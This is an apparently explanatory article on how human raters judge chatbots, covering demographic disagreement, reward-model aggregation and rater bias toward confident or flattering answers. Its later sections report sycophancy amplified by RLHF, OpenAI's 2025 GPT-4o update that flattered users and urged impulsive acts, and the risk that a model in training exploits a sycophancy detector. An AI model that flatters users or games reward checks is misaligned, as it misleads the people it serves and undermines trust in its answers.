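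Some models' ranks varied widely across the four qualities. Grok 3 was second on task performance but eighth on both communication style and fluidity. Magistral Medium was second on fluidity, seventh on task performance and 12th on trust. The paper's results section puts Gemini 2.5 Pro first for communication style, but its discussion section puts DeepSeek V3 first.

### Ties on trust

Participants called a tie in 10% of comparisons when choosing an overall winner, but in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. The leading models may have become about equally safe, or the subject may never have come up, since a chat about football tactics, for example, seldom tests a model's ethics. Petrova and colleagues also suggest that trust may be hard to judge in this kind of conversation.

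The last explanation probably matters a good deal, because health was the most common subject. Trustworthiness clearly matters there, but a rater without medical training often can't tell which of two confident answers is safer. The trust ranking has also been unstable. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, which announced the first results, gave Grok 3 a small lead on trust but warned readers not to rely on that lead. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on trust in the later paper, which included one more model and about 2,600 more comparisons.

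The paper recommends testing such qualities in specially designed scenarios. Prolific has since added a health evaluation in which practising clinicians check the models' advice, according to Prolific's *Leaderboards*.

### The leaders in July 2026

HUMAINE keeps adding models, so the paper's ranking is out of date. In June 2026, Google held the top three places with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Claude Fable 5 was fourth, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had dropped to fifth of 51 models.

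Bhatia (2026), in *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard*, reports that the leaderboard had 54 models by 10 July and that the top four had not changed. OpenAI's newest family, GPT-5.6, did surprisingly badly. Terra entered at 27th, Luna at 36th and Sol, the version built for the hardest reasoning, at 38th. All three ranked below the older GPT-5.2 Chat, which was 11th and would beat Sol in about two contests out of three.

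This illustrates the gap between benchmarks and preferences better than Gemini's rank on HELM does, because the family launched with strong results in coding and security. Bhatia points out that fewer than 3% of HUMAINE conversations involve technical assistance, and that about four in ten votes on task performance are ties. If both models can plan a trip competently, raters choose on other grounds, and they often found GPT-5.6's answers too brief. HUMAINE's ranking is therefore of little use to someone choosing a model for programming.

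The test's speed is also relevant to the claim that human evaluation is a bottleneck. More than 2,000 people compared the three models with others in nearly 2,900 conversations within a day of the launch. At the pay and session length in the paper, those conversations would have cost about £6,500. Each new model had about 1,100 comparisons, which Bhatia considers enough to place it in a tier but not to determine its exact rank. He ranks Terra somewhere in the twenties.

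### Younger and older raters

Age made the most difference to the rankings. Petrova and colleagues calculated how many places each model's rank within a group was from its overall rank, then averaged these distances. The average was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

Magistral Medium is the clearest example of a model whose ranking varied with raters' age. Among people aged 18 to 34, it ranked first in the US and second in the UK. Among those aged 55 or over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better among older people than younger ones, and older people ranked it first in both countries.

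Older participants also called more ties. On the overall question, the tie rate was 9.7% for the youngest band and 12.5% for the oldest. Petrova and colleagues describe this as a 29% rise in indecisiveness, though the absolute rise is only 2.8 percentage points. With about 8,000 comparisons in each band, the difference is unlikely to be chance. On task performance, the tie rate rose from 32% to 39%, while on communication style it stayed between 17% and 20% at every age. Petrova and colleagues suggest that younger people have clearer expectations of what a model should be able to do. But each group had its own tournament, so some of the difference could come from older participants seeing more evenly matched pairs.

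The rank shifts are harder to interpret, because chance would make ranks differ between groups even if everyone had the same tastes. There are six age groups, counting the two countries separately. If the comparisons were evenly divided, each group made about 4,000, and each model appeared in roughly 290 of them. A win rate from 290 votes has a standard error of about 3 points. If the models' true win rates were one point apart, chance alone would move the average model by more than two places in rankings based on each group's raw votes.

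Partial pooling removes some of this noise, so luck should account for less than that in HUMAINE, but the paper doesn't estimate how much less. The team could measure this by shuffling the age labels among participants, refitting the model and checking how far the ranks still move. The further they move, the less of the 2.8-place shift can be attributed to age. If they moved two places, for example, chance would explain most of it.

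The finding that age matters more than ethnicity or politics is more reliable than the estimated size of the effect. The eight ethnic and eight political groups each have fewer votes than an age group, so their raw results should be noisier, yet their average shifts were only about half as large. The order of ethnicity and politics is probably not meaningful. Prolific's first announcement described disagreement as moderate between ethnic groups and low between political groups, but in the paper political groups differ slightly more than ethnic groups.

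That announcement also said that the differences between groups were too small to fundamentally change the top of the ranking. The paper draws the bolder conclusion that a single leaderboard is insufficient. Both can be true because models in the middle of the ranking are so close together that a change of a point or two in win rate can move one several places. The demographic breakdown adds little for a developer that only wants to know whether Gemini 2.5 Pro beats its rivals.

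### Combinations that the model leaves out

HUMAINE's formula adds up the effects of age, ethnicity and politics, so it assumes that the difference between young and old Labour supporters is the same as between young and old Reform UK supporters. If it isn't, age and politics interact, and the formula's estimates will be wrong for some combinations. The reweighting could also be wrong, because it would need the number of young Reform UK supporters, not just the total numbers of young people and Reform UK supporters.

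Petrova and colleagues checked this with tie rates. For each pair of characteristics, they predicted the tie rate of every combination by adding the two separate effects, then compared the prediction with the actual rate. The table shows how much of the variation between combinations the separate effects could not explain, with the largest prediction error in brackets.

| Characteristics | United States | United Kingdom |
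|---|---|---|
| Age and politics | 7% (0.9 points) | 35% (3.6 points) |
| Age and ethnicity | 41% (2.0 points) | 29% (2.3 points) |
| Politics and ethnicity | 41% (1.9 points) | 50% (8.5 points) |

Most of the errors are small because tie rates didn't vary much, even though the percentages look alarming. Some of the UK combinations also contain very few observations, such as 26 for Black supporters of Reform UK. With a true tie rate of 10%, a sample of 26 has a standard error of about 6 points, so chance could easily produce an error of 8.5 points.

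A more basic problem is that tie rates only measure how often people name a winner. Two groups can both call a tie 10% of the time and prefer opposite models, so the check can't show whether HUMAINE misses combinations of characteristics that affect which model people prefer. The researchers kept the simpler formula because it is easier to interpret and because combinations of all three characteristics had a median of only 105 observations. That is reasonable for an overall ranking but riskier for estimating the preferences of a specific group, such as young Hispanic Republicans.

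### Two countries, short chats and an interested party

The study covers only the US and the UK, and Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that culture can strongly influence preferences. They did not balance the panel by gender, education or income. Their groups for supporters of five British parties did not include the Scottish National Party, and there was no separate group for people who support no party.

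Conversations were also short and limited to text. In six turns, a participant can notice an irritating tone, but not that a model forgets what the user said an hour ago or gives advice that turns out badly the following week. Participants were also not asked to judge the same pair twice, so it is unknown how much of the disagreement between them comes from people who would have answered differently on another day. Prolific plans to collect these repeat judgments.

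Prolific has a clear interest in the results. It sells custom evaluations that use the same method, and tells potential customers that their preference data "reflects whoever was easiest to recruit". A study showing that rankings depend on who the raters are helps it sell demographically balanced panels. The researchers published the votes, so outsiders can refit the ranking and run the shuffling test. But Prolific keeps the conversations private to stop developers from training on them, so nobody else can check GPT-4.1's classifications or see how often trust was relevant.

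The company also published a follow-up in June 2026 in which age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the differences between individuals' judgments, a result that makes its panels harder to sell.

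## How far demographics explain disagreement between raters

A difference too small to predict one person's vote can still change which model a whole group ranks higher, so the 1% figure can be true even though HUMAINE's own rankings changed noticeably with raters' age. In the same June 2026 report, *The State of HUMAINE*, Prolific also found that some models ranked three to four places higher in the United States than in the United Kingdom, and others the reverse.

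### What the 1% measures

Prolific found that demographic groups predicted about 1% of how much people wrote in their optional comments, which it took as a sign of how engaged they were. A later passage in the report describes the 1% as a finding about predicting how a single person will vote, but the figure is not about votes.

Prolific also sorted 48,864 votes into three families of judging styles, based on how raters' answers to the four specific questions compared with their overall choice. If a rater picked model A as the overall winner, each answer could also favour A, favour B or be a tie.

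| Judging style | Share of votes | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep | about 42% | The specific answers agree with the overall choice, with at most one tie |
| Focus | about 41% | Some answers agree with the overall choice and the rest are ties |
| Flip | about 17% | At least one answer favours the model that lost overall |

These styles were almost unrelated to demographics. Cramér's V, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when one fully determines the other, was about 0.05. Each style's share of the votes differed between demographic groups by about a percentage point.

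Neither result directly shows how well demographics predict which model a person will choose. The closest evidence is that adding a rater's profile and past judgements to Prolific's prediction model left its accuracy at about 66%.

### How a small difference reverses a ranking

Age can explain very little of the variation in raters' votes even when younger and older raters rank two models differently. Suppose 52% of younger raters prefer model X to model Y, 52% of older raters prefer Y, and the two groups are the same size. X ranks above Y among younger raters and below Y among older raters. Yet somebody who knows a rater's age can guess their vote correctly only 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation between age group and vote is 0.04, so age explains 0.04 squared, or 0.16%, of the variation in votes.

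The next table gives the same calculation for larger differences. Its last column shows the number of votes needed for a 90% chance of confirming a lead, calculated with Wilson Lee's formula.

| Preference for X in the two groups | Correct guesses from knowing the group | Variation explained | Votes needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% and 48% | 52% | 0.16% | 6,575 |
| 55% and 45% | 55% | 1% | 1,052 |
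| 60% and 40% | 60% | 4% | 263 |
| 70% and 30% | 70% | 16% | 66 |

Even if demographics explained only 1% of the variation in votes, a model could lead a rival by 35 points on Arena's scale in one demographic group and trail it by 35 in the other. That would be a large difference on a leaderboard where many models are nearly level.

Confirming that two groups prefer opposite models, each by 52 to 48, takes about 13,000 votes on that pair of models. Showing only that the groups differ, not which model each prefers, takes about half as many. Smaller samples easily produce false reversals. If both groups are evenly divided, different models will lead in the two groups about half the time.

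No group in HUMAINE comes close to these numbers for a single pair. Petrova and colleagues collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons per group, and 28 models form 378 pairs, so each group compared each pair about six times on average. The ranking model compensates by combining each model's results against many opponents, but its group rankings are still much less certain than its overall ranking.

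For any one model, a gap of three or four places between the two countries' rankings could also easily be luck. With 50,769 decisive votes and 51 models, each model appeared in about 2,000 votes on average, or 1,000 per country if they were evenly divided. The difference between its two win rates would then have a standard error of about 2 points. Three or four places also correspond to roughly 2 points, since in July the model in 11th place would have beaten the one in 38th in about two contests out of three.

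Related models ranked higher in the same country, which is more convincing. The DeepSeek models and Qwen's flagship ranked higher in the US, while the Claude Opus models and OpenAI's chat models ranked higher in the UK. Prolific describes the first group as strong on substance and the second as strong on style, but gives no margin of error for the differences between countries.

### Judging styles describe votes

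Judging styles seem to explain far more of the disagreement between raters than demographics do. For the pairs of models that Prolific compared most often, a model's share of the wins differed by 25 to 40 percentage points between styles.

Much of that difference is built into the method. Suppose model X writes warmly and model Y is more accurate. In one type of focus vote, the rater also judged the winner better on communication style and rated the models as tied on the other questions. X will win most of these votes because the winner must have the better style for the vote to get this label. Prolific computes the label from the rater's answers, so nobody can know it before the rater votes. The company acknowledges that a style describes a judgement without predicting it, and that styles cannot replace demographics in recruiting raters.

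Still, the 9,681 raters with at least two comparisons were on average 2.7 times as likely to use the same style again as they would be if styles were random, even when the models and topics differed. This might reflect a lasting trait, such as a reluctance to call ties.

A rater's past votes help predict whether they will call a tie. Given one comparison that ended in a tie and one that didn't, Prolific's prediction model correctly identified the tie 56% of the time without the rater's history and 65% to 70% of the time with it. The history did not help predict which AI model the rater would choose when they named a winner. Raters seem to differ more consistently in how readily they pick a winner than in which model they prefer.

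### Safety ratings in DICES

Demographic groups may disagree little about chats on cooking or football. They are more likely to disagree about safety, since whether a joke is harmful or a stereotype unfair may depend on whom it targets.

DICES, one of the datasets behind the *Forest vs Tree* simulations, was designed to test this. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes how people tried to provoke a chatbot into giving unsafe answers and raters then judged the conversations. In the smaller part, 123 Americans rated all 350 conversations. The team removed 19 raters for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104. The larger part has 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings each from a pool of 173 people in the US and India.

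Each rater in the smaller part answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" made the verdict unsafe. Of the 36,400 verdicts, just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. Safety experts also labelled every conversation and disagreed with the raters' majority on 34% of them. In 30% of conversations the expert label was unsafe and the majority's was safe, and in 4% the reverse was true. Using a majority vote explains some of this disagreement, because a conversation that 40 of 104 people find unsafe can still count as safe.

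Aroyo and colleagues report that some demographic characteristics influence safety ratings more than others. A related analysis, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), found no clear effect of ethnicity or gender alone, but a strong effect of the two combined. Women reported fewer safety risks than men among Asian raters, but more among White and South Asian raters. Averaging over everyone would largely cancel out these differences. HUMAINE's formula would also miss a pattern like this because it adds up separate effects.

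Studying combinations of demographic traits, such as ethnicity and gender, takes many raters. Dividing the 104 DICES raters by five ethnic groups and two genders leaves about ten per combination, so two unusually strict raters could noticeably change a group's average.

### Predicting a person from a group

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. If women on average rate a set of comments as more toxic than men do, a particular woman won't necessarily do so.

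Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested how much group membership helps to predict individual ratings. They used 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 Americans, about 22 per person. Their basic model had a shared part that processed each comment and a separate final layer for each rater, which learned how that person rated comments. A second version added a layer for each demographic group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34. In a third version, they shuffled the raters among the groups at random.

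The real demographic groups were no more useful than the shuffled ones. For women, the accuracy score (macro F1, which gives toxic and non-toxic labels equal weight) was 62.23 without groups, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with shuffled groups. Results by age, education and sexual orientation were similar, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

This is a strict test of demographics because the model already had examples of each person's ratings. Knowing that someone is 60 adds little if you have seen how they rated 15 other comments. A developer recruiting new raters has no such examples, so demographics could still be somewhat useful for a first guess. Orlikowski and colleagues also expect demographics to help more when the comments are about the groups being compared, as when gay and straight people rate homophobic comments.

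*Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that training a large language model on raters' gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve its predictions of their ratings, but training it on their own past ratings improved those predictions by a relatively large margin.

### Which tasks divide groups

The effect of personal characteristics varies widely between tasks. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) compared ten sets of ratings with votes in the 2012 US presidential election. For each dataset, they calculated how much of the variation could be explained by the available information about people, allowing for differences between the texts.

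| Judgement | Information about people | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential vote | demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 71.9% |
| Toxicity of social media comments | demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 10.6% |
| Social acceptability of actions, mostly US raters | demographics | 9.7% |
| Irony | demographics | 9.1% |
| Toxicity of tweets | demographics, attitudes | 4.5% |
| Sentiment of tweets | demographics, attitudes | 3.6% |
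| Social bias | demographics | 3.1% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | demographics | 2.9% |
| Toxicity, volunteers from 87 countries | demographics | 1.7% |
| Politeness of emails | demographics | 1.4% |
| Social acceptability, volunteers from 87 countries | demographics | 0.5% |

The election is an extreme case, partly because the survey included people's attitudes and behaviour as well as their demographics. In all ten sets of ratings, differences between the texts explained more of the variation than differences between the people. The two results for social acceptability, 9.7% and 0.5%, show how much the figures depend on the particular texts and raters, so the order of tasks in the middle of the table isn't reliable.

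*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, finds that gender, race, age and politics influence ratings mainly in socially charged tasks. They don't consistently explain differences when people judge sentiment, how similar two words are, or whether one sentence follows from another.

Even in socially charged tasks, some reported demographic effects may come from treating ratings by the same person as independent. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) re-analysed several collections of harmful language, including the offensiveness ratings in the table, which came from 262 people after filtering. The original analysis of those ratings had found differences between demographic groups. When Maurer and colleagues accounted for how strict or lenient each rater generally was, no demographic characteristic had a clear overall effect. The same was true in a collection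 of hate speech. However, their method deliberately shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero, so small differences may still exist.

Maurer and colleagues found that the presence of hateful words in a comment changed ratings more the older the rater was. A 25-year-old and a 65-year-old might give similar ratings to a comment with no such words but disagree about one that contains a slur. A developer who tests for an age effect on a mix of both kinds of comments could therefore miss it.

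### When some people choose for everyone

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, looked for disagreement. They used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries, and had them talk to 21 language models in late 2023. They asked participants to hold some conversations about their values, some about controversial issues and some about anything they liked. Each opening message went to up to four models, and participants rated the answers on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect".

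The ranking of models depended on who took part. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 fell four places among people in the US, the smallest Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa. These are the largest shifts among 21 models, so chance probably explains part of them. Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people introduced significant noise.

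Rankings also depended on the subject. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial issues but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the opposite. Older participants discussed elections and travel more than younger ones did, so a model could rank differently between age groups just because the groups asked about different things. Kirk and colleagues reduced this problem by using equal numbers of each conversation type, but people still chose their own topics.

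They then simulated what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew a panel from representative samples of Americans and Britons, found the model it rated highest on average, and measured how much the whole population liked that model. Some panels had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people chosen at random. Others had 100 people who were all men, all white or all aged 45 or over.

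Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. In the US, panels of 100 men made worse choices for the population than panels of 100 people drawn from the whole population. White panels made slightly better choices than representative panels for the American population as a whole, but worse choices for people who weren't white.

No single model would have suited everyone. The most popular model among Americans had only a 45% chance of getting the highest rating when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% if ratings were random. Even fewer people would have picked it from all 21 models.

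### Answers that are too similar

Raters can only disagree about the answers they see. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are grieving. Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If both models being compared give secular answers, the votes won't reflect this difference.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Meta, measured how often this happens. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as asking for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. One was a language model's default answer, and the team selected the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced.

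The values came from two scales that sociologists use to compare countries. One runs from traditional and religious to secular and rational, the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on self-expression. In every country, most people's choices averaged near the middle, but a substantial number fell towards each extreme, so nationality is a poor guide to what a particular person wants.

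The team then gave the same requests to 21 leading models. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, and their range covered only 41% of people's scores. When a model wrote four answers to the same request, on average only 15% of the sets contained an answer with traditional values. Asking the model for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

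Zhang and colleagues used the prompts from PRISM to try to teach models each of the four values. An AI judge picked the answer that better fitted the value. When the training used PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, the trained models beat the untrained ones in close to half of comparisons, as expected by chance. When it used deliberately varied answers from a single model, they won around 70% to 90%. More diverse raters would not have solved this problem, because the original answers gave them too little choice.

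Meta used the more varied method to build a public dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how raters disagree on the same prompt. The raters earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education.

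HUMAINE measures how much people disagree about the answers current models actually give. Similarity between those answers may be one reason its demographic differences are small. The YouGov survey probably overstates everyday disagreement, because the team chose answers to bring out differences in values. It does show how much people can disagree when the answers are clearly distinct.

### One reward model for conflicting groups

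Pooling ratings to train a model turns disagreement between groups into a single score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater's choice but is missing from the training data, such as the rater's identity or the instructions they were following.

They describe a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families. The developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and 20% have low incomes, and there are three possible answers. The values below are invented, and positive numbers mark answers that help a user.

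| Answer | Value to high-income users | Value to low-income users | Average value | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mention the grant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Mentions it in one line | −0.1 | 8 | 1.52 | 50% |
| Explains it at length | −2 | 10 | 0.4 | 20% |

The one-line answer has the highest average value because it barely inconveniences the majority and is very useful to everyone else. But high-income users still slightly prefer not to see the grant mentioned, so the answer that leaves it out wins 80% of its comparisons. The reward model gives that answer the highest score, and the chatbot learns not to mention the grant to anyone.

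A comparison records which answer a person preferred but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, as a result, no method can always rank answers by their average value across people, even with unlimited comparisons.

They also prove that, with enough comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, standard training instead produces a reward model that ranks answers by the average share of comparisons they win. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, and it doesn't always follow the majority. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B and B to C, while 40% prefer B to C and C to A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so it gets the highest score although most raters prefer A.

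If the developer leaves out C, A comes first, so including a weak answer can change which good answer wins. The rule also gives raters a reason to lie. If A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and A wins.

Giving raters conflicting instructions can do as much damage as disagreement between demographic groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a public Anthropic dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness ratings scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of the prompts. The figure was 52.4% for a model trained only on the helpfulness ratings and 25.1% for one trained on both.

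The proposed remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. A wide range means raters would probably disagree about the answer, and the developer can penalise it. In one version, this cut the rate of harmful preferences to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The penalty makes sense for jailbreaks, but it wouldn't help the low-income students, because it would also apply to the answers about the grant, which users disagree about.

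Another approach is to ask raters to compare three answers instead of two. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue for this in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, and point out that standard methods often assume that all raters have the same preferences.

### Whom to ask

One position is that developers should keep recruiting by demographics, even if demographics explain little about individuals. A developer knows a panel member's age before the study starts, and the census gives the number of people of that age, so the developer can reweight the results. A balanced panel also protects against the failures in PRISM's simulation, where panels of men or white people chose models that suited others less well. Prolific still recruits this way. But the evidence on individuals suggests that developers shouldn't use the results to predict what a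 particular 60-year-old wants.

A second position is that developers should measure the traits behind people's judgements. Prolific is inviting HUMAINE participants back to take tests of psychology, attitudes towards AI, decision-making and taste. It wants to know whether these predict how readily people name a winner and which qualities they weigh most, but doesn't necessarily expect them to predict which model a person will choose. The tests only have to predict better than demographics, whose association is about 0.1. If they do, Prolific will have a new way to select raters and a new product to sell. There is no census of personality traits, though, so reweighting a panel to match the population would be much harder.

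Developers could also measure what people value in an answer. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, had GPT-4o suggest reasons for 18,319 votes on Chatbot Arena, then grouped those reasons. Just 21 categories, such as clarity, thoroughness and accuracy, covered more than 89% of them. Models' ranks varied between categories. PaLM 2, for example, ranked sixth overall but 14th among votes that GPT-4o attributed to conciseness.

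A short list like this would be easy to turn into a questionnaire. But GPT-4o was told which answer had won before it suggested the reasons, so they may be plausible without being the voters' real motives. When 50 people judged the reasons for a sample of votes, they chose GPT-4o's suggestion more than 70% of the time, though they were also guessing at other people's motives.

A third position is that developers should ask the people a decision affects most. Orlikowski and colleagues cite research in which LGBTQ raters tended to find homophobic content more toxic than others did. A representative panel would include only a few LGBTQ raters, and the majority would outvote them. For the college chatbot, a separate panel of low-income students would have shown at once that the grant information was valuable. But it is hard to decide who counts as affected and how much extra weight to give their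 ratings. Members of an affected group also disagree with one another, so a few of them can't represent the whole group.

The choice of raters depends partly on whom developers consider "the public". Dai discusses three possibilities: users, participants in studies and polls, and anyone who wants to report a problem. Records of real use show what people do with AI, but they leave out non-users, such as people who object to a data centre in their area. Studies and polls can include non-users and ask everyone the same questions, but the setting is less natural. The choice of group can reverse the result. In one set of polls that Dai describes, AI experts and users of Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative.

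If anyone can report a problem, the reports won't represent users as a whole. People who come forward are probably unhappier than most, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how common a problem is. But open reporting can reveal rare faults that a panel would probably miss. If a fault affects one user in 10,000, a random panel of 1,000 users has about a 90% chance of including nobody who has experienced it, even if the developer carefully balances the panel by age and ethnicity.

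## Where human raters judge wrongly

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a plan for opening a café. One answer praises the plan, and the other points out that it leaves out the rent. A rater may vote for the praise because they didn't notice the missing rent, or because they noticed but found the praise nicer to read. These votes look identical in the data but call for different remedies. A rater who missed the problem needs help, such as more time or an accountant's comments. That help won't change the vote of a rater who saw the problem and preferred the praise anyway, so the developer has to ask a different question or correct for that preference.

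### A confident tone

A confident tone can please raters and make them miss mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to answer either cautiously or assertively, without showing raters this instruction. Crowd workers marked factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

| Tone requested | Answers with factual errors, by crowd workers' count | By the researchers' count |
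|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers got the order backwards, finding the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' figures are rough because they rest on about 60 answers per tone, and the researchers were not neutral judges of their own hypothesis. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for either problem to explain.

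Carelessness doesn't explain it well. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, raters marked down more than 97% of answers that belonged to a different question, so nearly all of the raters would have passed an attention check. The instructions also told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But looking up every claim is tedious, and raters have less reason to check an answer that sounds assertive.

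Other crowd workers scored the same answers for overall quality, and their scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. In the earlier experiment, a refusal to answer lowered the quality score far more than a factual error did. A reward model trained on such scores would penalize answers more for sounding unsure than for being wrong.

### Flattery, length and substance

The models in that experiment are now very old, but Prolific's June 2026 report on HUMAINE covers current ones. In each of 49,383 comparisons, an AI judge scored both models' answers on qualities such as flattery and length. A regression then estimated how much each quality helped a model win.

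The results in the table are odds ratios, with the models' general strength held fixed. The odds of winning are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so two equal models each have odds of 1. An odds ratio of 1.12 raises those odds to 1.12, or 112 wins for every 100 losses, which is a win rate of about 53%.

| Quality on which one side is a standard deviation ahead | Odds ratio | Win rate in an otherwise even contest |
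|---|---|---|
| Engagement with the user | 1.31 | 57% |
| Substance (achieving the user's goal) | 1.28 | 56% |
| Fit to the user's situation | 1.21 | 55% |
| Flattery | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.96 | 49% |
| Calibration (confidence that matches the evidence) | 0.91 | 48% |

Raters rewarded substance more than flattery, a better result than many critics of RLHF would expect, but they still slightly favored flattery. Flattery was almost unrelated to substance (a correlation of 0.04), so they weren't using it as a sign of a good answer. They also slightly preferred unjustified confidence to well-judged caution, much as Hosking and colleagues' raters did.

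Surprisingly, longer answers had no advantage in HUMAINE. An answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival won about 49% of the time, compared with about 56% on Chatbot Arena in 2024. The raters, topics and models all differ between the two, and current models may write so much that extra length no longer impresses raters.

All these scores come from an AI judge, which may confuse warmth with flattery. If its flattery scores contain random errors, the true effect is probably larger than 1.12, because such errors usually make an effect look smaller.

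Without the control for model strength, the odds ratio for flattery is 1.33, equivalent to a win rate of 57%. Prolific attributes about 60% of this larger effect to weak models that happen to be flattering. This explanation is hard to follow, because weak models lose more often, which should lower the odds ratio. The higher ratio suggests that the more flattering models were, on average, stronger.

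These biases matter little for a leaderboard. When Prolific removed the effects of flattery, length and unjustified confidence from its ranking, the new order had a correlation of 0.99 with the old one, although Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from fifth to tenth. Flattery doesn't raise a model's rank if every model flatters to a similar degree.

### How training magnifies a small bias

Training is more sensitive to a small bias because it pushes in the same direction again and again. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users who are wrong. In the simplest case, the reward model scores every agreeing answer higher than every correcting one by the same amount, g. Training then changes the odds that the model agrees:

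new odds = old odds × exp(β × g)

Here β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. A larger β means a weaker penalty for drifting away from the original model.

Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time (odds of 0.25), and its agreeing answers are one standard deviation more flattering than its corrections but otherwise no different. With HUMAINE's odds ratio of 1.12, g is the natural logarithm of 1.12, about 0.11, so each additional unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.12.

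| Training pressure β | Model agrees, with an odds ratio of 1.12 | With an odds ratio of 1.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 22% | 25% |
| 10 | 44% | 81% |
| 20 | 71% | 99% |

Raters who favour flattery by only 53 to 47 can therefore produce a model that agrees with most mistaken users. Controlling for model strength matters because a reward model that learns the uncorrected figure will push much harder towards agreement, as the last column shows.

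Training can also amplify raters' preference for accuracy. If they reward it enough for corrections to score higher than agreement, the model becomes less sycophantic. To measure how often each happens, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they had a model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made the model agree more often on those questions and less often on the rest.

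Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.11 would cancel the bias and leave the model agreeing 20% of the time. They prove that their version changes the trained model as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. The method also needs software that can reliably detect agreement, which is difficult when a user only hints at a belief. A model under training may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

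They also suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the misconception. Voters on Arena and HUMAINE rate answers to their own prompts, so they may be poor judges of whether those prompts rest on a mistake.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

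The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none named sycophancy, and no test in the launch process measured it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the experts' unease and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

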